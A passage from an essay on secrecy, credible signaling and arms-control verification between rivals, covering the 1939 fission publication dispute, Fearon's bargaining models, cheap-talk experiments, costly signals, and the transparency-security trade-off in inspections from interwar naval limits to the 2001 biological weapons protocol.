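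The unilateralist's curse explains part of this. Joliot's group believed that industrial nuclear power was much closer than a bomb, so they saw less harm in publishing than Szilard did. But they also had reasons to publish that the model does not include. If someone else published first, they might lose the credit and research funding. They doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact, which as far as they knew came from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. A mistaken American press release suggested that the main result was already out. They also thought that manuscripts passing between laboratories in four countries would probably reach Germany and the Soviet Union, a risk that even a sincere promise from Szilard could not have removed.

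The French estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government, while German scientists wrote to two different ministries. Weart concludes that the publication set off officially supported research in both countries, and perhaps in the Soviet Union. Bostrom and colleagues credit the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat with triggering the British bomb project by confiding in his colleagues after war broke out, but Thomson had become alarmed months earlier. If Joliot had withheld the estimate, that might only have delayed the research, since the discovery of fission was already public.

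### How the silence finally took hold

War changed the physicists' minds. In early 1940 Szilard withheld his paper on how a nuclear reactor might work. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to withhold a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, eventually persuaded Fermi to keep the measurement secret. German scientists later concluded, wrongly, that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to deuterium, but never obtained enough of it. But the secrecy also misled French scientists who had escaped to Britain. They preferred deuterium too, and the British followed their lead.

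People cannot protect a secret if they do not recognise it as one. Szilard persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper predicting the element later named plutonium, which became the explosive in one type of atomic bomb. Shortly afterwards, in June 1940, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley published the first step towards making plutonium, because they had not seen the connection with fission.

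Their article caused protests from as far away as Britain. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, was already asking journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee before printing them. The committee would circulate sensitive papers to a few researchers, and Breit expected to publish them later with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. This protected the authors' claims to their discoveries, one of the concerns that had made Joliot refuse. A single author could also no longer easily end the silence, because the editors had agreed to wait for the committee's verdict. Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, without government help. By then German troops were overrunning France, so fear may have contributed as much to this success as the committee's design did. The historian Alex Wellerstein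 told Grace that Szilard's earlier campaign had nevertheless prepared physicists for this kind of review, which later became part of the government's wartime secrecy.

### What Flerov noticed

The new secrecy was hard to hide. TIME reported the "voluntary censorship" of American scientific publications and said the *Physical Review* had so little to print that it now appeared monthly instead of twice a month. Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist who had helped discover that uranium can split spontaneously, searched the journals for work on fission. According to the Linda Hall Library, he found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published anything on it for two years. He concluded that they must be working on a bomb, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet programme.

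Suppose a reader in Flerov's position starts with a 20 per cent belief that the Americans have a secret project. A silence like this has a 90 per cent chance of occurring if the project exists, and a 10 per cent chance if it doesn't, since there could be other causes, such as physicists moving to unrelated war work. The silence then raises the reader's belief to about 69 per cent. These figures are invented, but the inference is strong whenever an active field goes quiet for no other obvious reason.

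Such inferences can also be right by luck. In January 1939 a secretary at Columbia opened a telegram by mistake, and Szilard learned that it described Joliot's experiments as secret. He guessed that Joliot was working on fission. Joliot was doing so by the time Szilard wrote to him, but the telegram may have been about something else.

Flerov's letter is weaker evidence that silence changed Soviet policy. By October 1941, Soviet intelligence already had a secret British report on the military use of atomic energy, according to Dyakov and Gurevich (2013) in *Участие в атомном проекте СССР*, a history from the Leningrad institute where Flerov had worked. A review of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb in The New York Review of Books says it is unclear whether the letter alone would have made a difference. Stalin also had intelligence about a German project. The silence certainly alerted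 Flerov, but spies may have done more to persuade the Soviet state.

Secrecy that begins only after an important discovery can show a rival when to start looking. If physicists had begun to withhold their work earlier, the change might have revealed less. Szilard had suggested something similar in 1935, but leading British physicists thought his chain reaction was unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he had in mind then.

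## Why a rival's word is hard to believe

Flerov had to guess at the American bomb project from what physicists had stopped publishing. A government can also ask its rival directly, but may not believe the answer. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. As Fearon recounts, the warning had little effect in Berlin. Three days earlier Gottlieb von Jagow, who ran the German foreign office, had written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Russia did mean to fight, but it would have had reason to give the same warning if it had been bluffing.

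### Why rivals discount honest statements

Fearon's argument about private information has four steps.

1. Because war is costly, both sides would prefer some settlement.
2. Each side has private information about its strength and its resolve, meaning its willingness to fight rather than give way.
3. Each side can gain by misstating this information. It may exaggerate to win concessions, as Soviet leaders did in the years of the supposed "missile gap". It may also hide its strength to keep the advantage of surprise, or hide its resolve to avoid looking like the aggressor.
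4. Each side knows that the other has these motives, so it discounts what the other tells it, even when it is true.

Fearon illustrates the first step with two states dividing $100. Either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking everything. War is then worth an average of $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. If both were certain of winning, each would value war at $80, and no split could satisfy both. But rational states should realise that they cannot both be right, and they could settle the question by pooling what they know. Fearon therefore thought that explaining a war by a lack of information also requires explaining why the two sides withhold information from each other.

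Suppose A demands a share of the $100 and B can accept or fight. A's cost of war is still $20. There is a 40 per cent chance that B is resolute and puts its cost of war at $10, and a 60 per cent chance that B is reluctant and puts it at $40. War is worth $40 to a resolute B and $10 to a reluctant one. If A demands $60, B accepts in either case. If A demands $90, a reluctant B accepts but a resolute B fights, which leaves A with $30 on average. The larger demand is worth an average of $66 to A, compared with a certain $60 from the smaller one, so A makes the larger demand and runs a 40 per cent risk of war.

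A resolute B would like to tell A that it will fight. But a reluctant B would gain $30 by persuading A of the same thing, so A learns nothing from the announcement. Fearon proved more generally that if B loses nothing by making an announcement and A does not choose its demand at random, A will make the same demand whatever B says.

B can make its words more credible by mobilising troops or signing an alliance, because a state reluctant to fight might not want to do either. These acts can also increase the danger. Mobilisation shows resolve partly because it creates a risk of war, which a resolute state fears less.

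In 1914 the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, also hid information, because he feared that Germany would look like the aggressor if others learned how firmly it supported Austria's plans. He therefore avoided asking Britain directly what it would do, and pretended to go along with a British proposal for a conference. Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, by which time it was harder for Austria and Germany to back down. Some historians think that German leaders wanted the war, in which case disbelief explains less of what happened.

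### When full information is not enough

The commitment problem can block a bargain even between two sides with no secrets from each other. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who understand each other perfectly. Both prefer peace to a gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. With no sheriff to enforce a promise of peace, neither can make one the other would believe.

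In the $100 example, suppose that attacking first raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 75 per cent. A surprise attack is then worth $55 to either state, and no split of the $100 gives both that much. Fearon doubted that advantages this large explain many wars, since European leaders who believed in striking first had lived at peace with the same weapons until July 1914. He thought it more plausible that smaller advantages make other disputes harder to settle, by leaving fewer splits that both sides would keep.

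The rising state in the earlier example need not have any secrets from its weaker neighbour either. Fearon pointed out that the neighbour may attack even if it expects no attack itself, because it fears the peace it will have to accept later. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies this argument to a state about to develop artificial superintelligence, and claims that private information and especially commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war. A rival might attack such a state even if it believed everything the state said about its present intentions.

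### A promise that either kind of rival would make

Words should matter more in a stag hunt. Fearon thought that two states could easily solve it by talking if coordination were their only difficulty. The mathematician Robert Aumann had already given a reason to doubt this in *Nash Equilibria are not Self-Enforcing* (1990). In the earlier stag hunt table, each side does better if its rival holds back, whether that side plans to hold back too (4 instead of 0) or to race (3 instead of 2). With either plan, it would therefore say "I will restrain myself" to encourage its rival to hold back. The rival learns only that the speaker wants it to hold back, which it already knew.

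Such a promise is cheap talk, meaning that the speaker loses nothing by making it and is not bound by it. The economist Joseph Farrell thought its value might depend on when the speaker decides what to do. Aumann's argument is compelling if the speaker has already chosen to race. But a speaker that has yet to decide, and expects its rival to believe it, does best by keeping its word, which gives it a payoff of 4 rather than 3.

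Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, tested Aumann's argument on 160 people at the University of Manchester. In both of their games, two players who cooperated earned 1,000 points each, and a player who cooperated alone earned nothing. In the first game, the safe choice earned 800 points whatever the other player did, so a player who intended to play safe had no reason to mislead anyone. In the second game, which is the kind Aumann had in mind, the safe choice earned 900 points if the other player cooperated and 700 if not. Each person played ten rounds against different opponents. In half the sessions, both players first announced what they intended to do.

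In *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, Charness (2000) ran a similar experiment with 252 people in Barcelona, but only one member of each pair sent a message, on paper. In some sessions the sender had to choose an action before writing the message, and the receiver knew this.

| Experiment | Pairs that both cooperated, without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues, fixed payoff for playing safe | 2% | 70% |
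| Clark and colleagues, Aumann's pattern | 5.5% | 18.5% |
| Charness, Aumann's pattern, message before action | 16% | 86% |
| Charness, Aumann's pattern, action before message | 16% | 38% |
| Charness, prisoner's dilemma | not tested | 2% |

In Manchester, messages helped much less when the payoffs followed Aumann's pattern. Even after both players had promised to cooperate, fewer than half of their choices were cooperative, compared with more than 96 per cent in the other game. Messages also raised the share of pairs in which one player cooperated and the other did not, from 27 to 47 per cent. Cooperating under Aumann's pattern required slightly more confidence in the other player (87.5 per cent instead of 80), which may explain part of the difference, but without messages people played the two games in much the same way.

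The Barcelona results contradict the claim that such promises carry no information. In one of Charness's games, as in the stag hunt table, cooperating made sense only for a player at least two-thirds confident that the other would cooperate. A message raised joint cooperation in that game from 21 to 84 per cent. The order of message and choice also mattered, as Farrell had suggested. In the prisoner's dilemma, 79 per cent of senders promised to cooperate, but hardly anyone did.

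Charness also tried the Manchester payoffs with his own procedure, and 84 per cent of pairs cooperated. He could not say whether the difference came from the paper messages, from having only one sender or from the people taking part. If such details can matter this much among students playing for about $10, it is hard to predict how much talk would help two governments. A government may also have decided on its programme before it promises restraint, and messages worked less well when players made their decision first.

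### How words could still stop a race

In a stag hunt, a small chance that the rival is aggressive can start a race. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, modelled how fear of the rival spreads and how talk might stop it. Baliga and Sjöström (2011), in *The Hobbesian Trap*, gave a simpler version, illustrated here with invented numbers. Joint restraint is worth 0 to each side. Racing lowers a side's payoff by an amount that only it knows, and any amount from 0 to 10 is equally likely. A side that races alone also gains 0.1, and a side that restrains itself while the other races loses 12.

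One per cent of possible rivals have a cost of racing below 0.1 and will race whatever the other side does. A side with a cost of 0.2 would hold back if it were sure its rival would too, but a 1 per cent chance of losing 12 is enough to make it race. About 2 per cent of possible rivals are now certain to race, which leads those with slightly higher costs to race as well. By the eighteenth round of this reasoning, everyone races, although 99 per cent would have held back if they had been sure the other side would.

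If each side can say "Hawk" or "Dove" before it decides, Aumann's reasoning implies that each should say whatever is most soothing, because each wants its rival to hold back. Baliga and Sjöström replied that some sides care more about finding out what the rival will do, so they can do the same. With such sides, the model has a stable outcome in which messages are informative.

| Kind of side | Cost of racing | Share of possible rivals | Message |
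|---|---|---|---|
| Very tough | below 1.5 | 15% | Dove |
| Fairly tough | 1.5 to 2.05 | 5% | Hawk |
| Peaceable | above 2.05 | 80% | Dove |

If one side says "Hawk" and the other "Dove", both race. If both say "Hawk", both hold back, because neither can be very tough. If both say "Dove", peaceable sides hold back and very tough ones race. A fairly tough side says "Hawk" because it will then know what its rival will do. A very tough side says "Dove" so that it can race while peaceable rivals hold back. About one "Dove" in six is therefore a lie, but peaceable sides still do better by taking the risk. The chance that both sides hold back rises from zero to about 63 per cent.

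As the share of rivals that would always race shrinks towards zero, talk can reduce the chance of a race almost to zero. With the other numbers unchanged, the arrangement breaks down once that share exceeds about 8 per cent. The arrangement also requires both sides to understand that two threats mean peace, and the model has another stable outcome in which they ignore each other's messages and race. The model therefore shows, contrary to Aumann, that talk can work, but it gives little reason to expect rivals to find the arrangement by themselves.

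Hitler acted like the lying dove when he agreed in 1935 to limit the German fleet to 35 per cent of the British one. Baliga and Sjöström say he did not intend to respect the treaty. By contrast, they suggest that the United States and the Soviet Union may both have been sincere when they signed the test ban treaty of 1963.

### When defence looks like aggression

Rivals also judge each other by their actions, and can misread those too. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis described a spiral in which each side's defensive moves convince the other that it is hostile. As the SAASS Comps Prep Wiki, a study guide, summarises the error behind this, state A may treat B's arms purchases as a sign of aggression without applying the same reasoning to its own.

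Suppose A thinks B is 70 per cent likely to be peaceful and restrain itself, just above the 2/3 that A needs in the stag hunt. B then buys arms. An aggressive B would do this 90 per cent of the time, and a peaceful B would do it 80 per cent of the time because it is afraid of A. The purchase should therefore reduce A's confidence only to about 67.5 per cent, and A should still hold back. But A knows that it means no harm and assumes that B knows this too, so it thinks a peaceful B would buy arms only 20 per cent of the time. A's confidence falls to 34 per cent, and it races. B can then make the same mistake about A.

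A spiral can happen without such a mistake. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, for example, everyone reasons correctly and still races. Some sources define the term more narrowly, though. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare use "spiral" only for conflicts fed by misperception and separate these from conflicts that arise from security competition.

Jervis contrasted the spiral with deterrence, in which the danger comes from an aggressor who doubts that others will resist. Threats may stop an aggressor but frighten a peaceful rival into arming, while concessions may calm a frightened rival but encourage an aggressor. According to other notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, with either kind of rival a state can cause a war with a policy it expected to make the rival comply.

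### A gesture that only a trustworthy side would make

A costly signal is an act that reveals a party's intentions because a party with other intentions would not find it worthwhile. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, found that trustworthy rivals can reassure each other this way if they are willing to take greater risks for joint restraint than untrustworthy ones are. In his model, the two sides face two successive decisions, whose stakes can differ. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, give payoffs that show how such signaling works.

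In the second decision, a trustworthy side gets 2 from joint restraint and 1 from racing alone. For an untrustworthy side, these payoffs are reversed. Either kind gets 0 if both race and loses 1 if it alone shows restraint. Suppose each side sees only a 20 per cent chance that the other is trustworthy. If this were their only decision, both would race, because even a trustworthy side would need at least a 50 per cent chance of the other's restraint to hold back.

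Suppose the rivals first face a similar decision with smaller stakes, such as whether to stop testing one kind of weapon. Trustworthy sides hold back the first time, and do so again only if the other side also held back. If the first stakes are half as large, a trustworthy side that holds back can expect to lose 0.2 at first, because its rival will probably exploit it. But it has a 20 per cent chance of meeting another trustworthy side and getting 2 in the second decision, which is worth 0.4. Its total is 0.2, compared with 0.1 if it races. An untrustworthy side that also holds back at first can expect to lose 0.3, then gain 0.4 by betraying any rival it has fooled. Its total is 0.1, compared with 0.2 if it races at once.

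| Stakes of the first decision, relative to the second | Trustworthy side: hold back / race | Untrustworthy side: hold back / race |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.32 / 0.04 | 0.28 / 0.08 |
| 50% | 0.20 / 0.10 | 0.10 / 0.20 |
| 100% | 0.00 / 0.20 | −0.20 / 0.40 |

At 20 per cent, the gesture is so small that an untrustworthy side would make it too, while at 100 per cent even a trustworthy side would not risk it. Kydd concluded that trustworthy rivals can always find a suitable size between these extremes, however little they trust each other at first. Offensive realists, a group of international relations scholars, doubt this. They argue that a state must assume the worst about others, and that a gesture large enough to persuade a rival will usually be too dangerous to make.

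Yoder and Haynes tested the model by having people play the game in a laboratory. Gestures helped most when the stakes were intermediate, as Kydd predicted. But trustworthy players cooperated much less often than the model implies, and those who started with less trust found it harder to reassure each other. Players knew the payoffs and the size of each decision, whereas governments must guess at both. A gesture meant as a serious sacrifice may look trivial to a rival that values the concession less.

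### Strength that a side cannot show

Some claims are hard to prove because proving them would make them false. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders believed that they could almost certainly defeat Japan, and refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Fearon attributes much of this disagreement to private information. The Japanese had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and knew how much their own army had improved. The Russians would not have believed Japan if it had simply announced its strength, and Japan could not explain its plan of attack without making the plan less likely to work. Many Russians' contempt for the Japanese army may also have contributed, but the historian Ian Nish suggested that Japanese secrecy could have encouraged this contempt.

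*Conceal or Reveal?* (Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long, 2020) describes the same choice for secret military capabilities in general. Revealing a capability may impress a rival, but it also lets the rival prepare a defence. The state loses less by revealing it if the rival would find it hard to respond, or if the state has other ways to do the same job. For instance, a state that can track enemy submarines may gain by revealing this if the enemy cannot make them quieter, but should keep it secret if a cheap change would hide them again.

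Cyber weapons are an extreme case, because many depend on a flaw in a rival's software that the rival can fix once it finds out. In *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (2017), Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay consider a state that has secretly found a way to disrupt its enemy's nuclear command system. The state cannot use this ability as a threat without risking losing it. The enemy therefore still believes its own nuclear threats are sound, and both sides may stand firm in a crisis because each thinks it has the advantage.

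A side may also hide its strength even when showing it would do no damage. In *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (2008), Adam Meirowitz and Anne Sartori argue that states have reason to keep rivals guessing about how heavily they have armed, even though this can lead to war. Suppose A can pay $10 to raise its chance of winning a war from 30 to 70 per cent, and B then offers A a share of the $100 in dispute. War costs each side $20, so fighting is worth $10 to A if it hasn't armed and $50 if it has. If B can see A's strength, A will arm, B will offer $50, and there will be no war.

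If B cannot see whether A has armed, neither side can safely be predictable. A would not spend money on arms if it knew that B would always offer $50, and B would offer only $10 if it knew that A had not armed. In the only stable outcome, A arms half the time and B offers $50 three-quarters of the time. An unarmed A then gets $40 on average, instead of the $10 it would get if B could see that it was unarmed. But one time in eight, B offers $10 to an armed A, and they fight.

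In this example, secrecy halves the chance that A arms but creates a risk of war. In *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, Baliga and Sjostrom found a similar trade-off in a model of a small country that can refuse arms inspections. Ambiguity gave the country less reason to acquire new weapons but did not always protect it from attack.

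## Why proof of restraint can expose military secrets

A state that cannot persuade its rival with words can let in the rival's inspectors. They cannot observe a government's resolve, but they can visit factories and count missiles. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) pointed out that inspectors with enough access would notice cheating at once, so neither side would need to trust the other. Yet rivals seldom agree to limit their weapons, and the world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016.

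Coe and Vaynman blame the transparency-security trade-off, the conflict between showing enough to prove compliance and hiding enough to stay safe. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack the base or how strong the state's other forces are.

### Two thresholds

In Coe and Vaynman's model, state A monitors state B, which might arm in secret. A must have enough access that the risk of being caught deters B from cheating (the transparency requirement), but A must not learn so much that it would rather attack B, or arm against it, than keep the deal (the security requirement). The first requirement sets the minimum access a deal needs, and the second sets the maximum B can safely allow. A deal that relies on inspections can exist only if the minimum is no greater than the maximum.

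Suppose A and B would split $100 evenly under a deal, while an arms race would leave each with $30. If B arms in secret and A fails to notice, B gets $90. If A notices, they return to the race and B gets $30. If A detects cheating with probability *t*, B gets an average of 90 − 60*t* dollars by cheating. B keeps the deal only if this is no more than $50, so *t* must be at least 2/3.

Access also makes A stronger. Suppose complete access, which is certain to reveal cheating, would add $25 to what A gets from a race, and partial access adds a proportionate amount. With access level *t*, A can then get 30 + 25*t* dollars by turning on B. This is at most $50 if *t* is no more than 80 per cent, so any level of access between 67 and 80 per cent will support a deal. But if the sites A inspects are next to B's most sensitive defences, complete access might add $50. The safe limit then falls to 40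 per cent, which is below the 67 per cent minimum, so no level of access works.

| What complete access adds to A's payoff from a race | Least detection that deters B | Most detection that is safe for B | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 100% | Yes |
| $25 | 67% | 80% | Yes |
| $50 | 67% | 40% | No |

Offering B a better bargain doesn't help in the last case. If B's share rises to $60, a 50 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter it, but A's share falls to $40 and the safe limit drops to 20 per cent. A deal would be possible if cheating were less valuable. If secret arms would bring B only $60 instead of $90, for example, a 33 per cent chance of detection would be enough. For this reason, Coe and Vaynman expect a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons to need less monitoring than a complete ban, under which a few hidden weapons would matter more.

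Sometimes A's own spies and satellites can detect cheating often enough that B does not need to admit inspectors, so the trade-off does not arise.

If access reveals nothing useful beyond whether B is cheating, as in the first row of the table, a deal is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat. Even if secret arms would win B the whole $100, a 71 per cent chance of detection would deter it. Inspections can thus solve B's commitment problem, but they may create one for A, because A cannot credibly promise not to exploit what it learns.

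This result assumes that A acts on what it finds. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research institute, argues that Washington is typically reluctant to confront rivals over violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. If A ignored half the cheating it found, B would face only a 50 per cent chance of punishment even with perfect detection, which is too low to deter it in this example.

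### Where the trade-off has appeared

Coe and Vaynman looked for the trade-off in three settings. One was the period between the world wars, when the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep track of it. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production, and conscription gave countries a reserve of trained men. France wanted inspections for any limits on land or air forces, and the Allies had already shown in defeated Germany that such inspections could work.

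Britain refused inspections. The Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which was acceptable only as long as other countries did not know. Ministers also worried about France. Britain had promised in the Locarno treaty to help protect France from a German attack, and inspections meant to reassure rivals might have weakened the alliance by showing that Britain could not keep that promise.

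In 1964 the United States proposed freezing the number of long-range missiles and bombers, and demanded inspections. The Soviet Union rejected the inspections, and Coe and Vaynman cite evidence that American officials did not want Soviet inspectors in their own factories either. The SALT I agreement of the 1970s relied on satellites instead. It limited silos and submarines because satellites could count those more reliably than missiles.

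Satellites could not track the smaller, mobile missiles that the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 abolished, so American negotiators first proposed inspections at any time and in any place. Officials then realised how much the Soviets would see under the same rule. Some called it the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into the factory that made the breakfast cereal. The final treaty allowed narrower inspections, helped by a scanner that could identify a banned missile without revealing the details of others.

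Soviet leaders also changed their minds about how much inspections could harm them. When the Politburo discussed inspections of conventional forces in 1986, the head of the General Staff, Sergei Akhromeev, objected that foreigners would "see all that shame", meaning weak and disorganised divisions. The politicians outvoted him. They had come to believe that the generals were mostly hiding incompetence, which was embarrassing but not a danger to the country. Revealing incompetence could still carry some danger, though, since a disorganised division is easier to defeat.

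The third setting is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, attribute this to Saddam Hussein's fear of being overthrown. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security, and he lived in the palaces that were large enough to hide a laboratory. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was helping his domestic opponents. In recordings of their meetings, Saddam and his officials discuss the threat that inspections posed to the regime. Senior American officials took his obstruction as evidence that he had weapons.

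Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off, Iraq could have proved its compliance and avoided the 2003 war. This is harder to establish than the fact that Saddam was afraid, because Iraq planned to resume its programmes once sanctions ended. The United States was also already trying to overthrow him, and might not have stopped just because inspectors found nothing.

The arms races in these three settings account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. The trade-off therefore arose in some very large races, but the figure doesn't measure how much of the spending it caused.

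### Whether rivals want limits at all

Arms control may be rare simply because rivals do not want to limit the weapons that matter most to them. The National Institute for Public Policy doubts that hostile states will give up capabilities they consider critical to their political goals. Weisiger (2024) also argues in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that the question of why adversaries negotiate comes before the question of how to design inspections.

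States that do negotiate may want something other than a cheaper balance of power. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) lists advantage over an opponent as one of three main purposes, alongside disarmament and stability. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) argues that the superpowers used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance.

Coe and Vaynman reply that a state seeking superiority should still prefer to get it cheaply. If both sides know that a race would leave A ahead, they can agree on that outcome without paying for the race. Coe and Vaynman respond similarly to scholars who blame domestic politics for the lack of agreements. If inspections didn't risk exposing military secrets, a government could accept whatever inspections its most suspicious critics demanded.

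The reply about superiority works only if the rivals agree on how a race would end. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the only thing either side doesn't know about the other is whether B is secretly arming. But if each rival expects to win, as in Fearon's example of war, there may be no division that satisfies both, however good the inspections are. The 1964 freeze may have failed partly for a related reason. It would have left the Soviet Union with fewer weapons than the United States, and Soviet negotiators objected to that as well as to inspections. By the time of SALT I, satellites had improved, but the two sides were also closer to parity.

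The INF negotiations are stronger evidence for the trade-off. Both governments had agreed on which missiles to abolish, but they were still arguing about inspections less than a month before they completed the treaty.

### Technologies that are hard to inspect safely

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) asked why the trade-off is worse for some weapons than for others. Almost every military technology also has civilian uses, so they looked at two ways technologies differ.

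Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how a state develops and deploys it, and how quickly civilian equipment can be converted. When the two uses look alike, a deal requires more access for inspectors. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors of a widely used technology will come across more secrets unrelated to the agreement, so a state can safely allow less access.

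Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies, some of which changed category over time, so their study covers 29 episodes. The table shows the number of episodes in which states reached at least one agreement.

| | Few uses | Widely used in the armed forces, the economy or both |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to tell apart** | 2 of 2, including long-range missiles since 1970 | 16 of 16, including warships and aircraft |
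| **Military use hard to tell apart** | 3 of 6, including nuclear technology | 1 of 5, including cyber weapons and recent drones |

The Biological Weapons Convention has no means of verification. Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart because the same plant can enrich uranium for power stations or bombs. But states accepted international inspections of these plants, which reveal little about the rest of their forces. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but did not mention a wider military risk.

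States reached agreements in all 18 episodes where military use was easy to recognise and in only four of the 11 where it was not. Integration made a difference only in the second group. Widely used technologies whose military use was easy to recognise did better than the "modest" prospects Vaynman and Volpe predicted, although states often avoided or restricted inspections. Three of the 16 episodes involving these technologies concerned limits imposed on defeated countries, which are weak evidence about voluntary bargains.

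*Dual Use Deception* rates 23 episodes as strong support for the theory, one as moderate support, five as neutral and none as against it. Vaynman and Volpe themselves classified both the technologies and the outcomes, so these ratings are weaker evidence than independent ones would be.

Space weapons are a better test, because the technology changed while the rivals stayed the same. In the 1960s American intelligence could identify the purposes of Soviet satellites, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for inspections. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans struggled to find a way to prove the Shuttle harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections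 could disclose information and create an unacceptable risk. Relations had also worsened by then, but the talks had stalled over this problem before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979.

Vaynman and Volpe also explain SALT I differently from Coe and Vaynman. In the early 1960s both superpowers launched missiles and space rockets from similar pads. Later they moved missiles into silos, where analysts could easily tell them from space rockets. Vaynman and Volpe argue that this move mattered independently of better satellites. Either change would have reduced the need for inspections.

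Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states should limit what rivals do with a technology, instead of who may have it, when the technology is both hard to recognise and widely used, as they expect AI to be. The drawback is that a state can respond only after the harm is done.

### The biological weapons protocol of 2001

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned an entire class of weapons but included no way to check compliance. Talks on a protocol to strengthen it began in 1995 (Whitehair and Brugger, *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*). Negotiators had to design inspections that would reassure governments without exposing the secrets of drug and biotechnology companies, according to NTI, an organisation that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats. The United States would also have to allow at home any access it wanted in Russia or Iran.

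On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft. In *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (Mahley, 2001), he said that it would not improve the ability to verify compliance and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. By his account, the draft missed both thresholds, offering less access than was needed and more than was safe. If both claims were true, no adjustment could have saved it, because more access would have put more secrets at risk and less would have made compliance harder to verify. *Proposed Biological Weapons Protocol Unfixable, U.S. Official Says* (Kellerhals, 2001) reported that the United States also said it was concerned about export controls.

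Later research gives more weight to military secrets than to commercial ones. Coe and Vaynman cite Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, whose history of the Soviet biological weapons programme found that even after the programme was discovered, the United States passed up the chance to inspect Russian biodefence sites in the 1990s, "primarily to protect its own biodefense program". SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, reported that the United States had several secret projects to improve its defences against biological weapons. Some people in industry were open to inspections, and the Washington research centre CSIS recruited more than a dozen senior scientists and managers from companies to plan trial inspections of industrial sites.

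Politics also played a part. The Arms Control Association notes that earlier American administrations had supported work on verification, and that the Clinton administration had started the protocol talks. The Bush administration rejected the draft and, according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, opposed the whole idea of a legally binding protocol. This could reflect a general dislike of such treaties, but Mahley gave a technical reason. In a passage that Dando and Whitby (2025) quote, he said that the traditional approach to verification could not work for biological weapons. That is plausible, because the technology's military and civilian uses are so hard to tell apart.

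Not every American expert agreed. Earlier that month, the former ambassador James Leonard had said that the protocol was imperfect but would make the United States safer, at the same House hearing where Mahley testified (Mahley 2001, *The Biological Weapons Convention*). The desire to protect biodefence secrets predated the Bush administration, so it cannot alone explain why American policy changed in 2001. Other governments may have had objections too. The Acronym Institute reports that some diplomats suspected other delegations of endorsing the draft to win easy credit, because they expected the United States to reject it.

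### The Soviet refusal of Open Skies

In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's aircraft photograph their territory. The Soviet Union refused this "Open Skies" plan, saying the flights would be used for spying. The photographs would have provided intelligence, but that objection does not explain what Soviet leaders feared the Americans would do with it.

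Internal Soviet records are scarce, so Coe and Vaynman rely mainly on American documents about Soviet attitudes to inspections in general. A paper prepared for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1963 concluded that the main Soviet concern was military, because access to Soviet territory could reveal targets and help the United States destroy Soviet forces in a first strike. The paper also mentioned that Soviet leaders objected, for political reasons, to any authority on their territory that they did not control.

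The two countries also had different amounts to lose. In 1951 the CIA estimated that inspections would teach the United States more about general conditions in the Soviet Union than the Soviet Union would learn about those in America, because Soviet society was so closed. But it also estimated that Soviet inspectors would gain heavily from a close look at American atomic research. In 1959 the Soviet Union accepted inspections in Antarctica, where they did not threaten its military secrets. This suggests that it did not reject all inspection on principle. The evidence supports the view that the Soviet Union feared exposure, but most of it is American and none of it records how Soviet leaders reached their decision in 1955.

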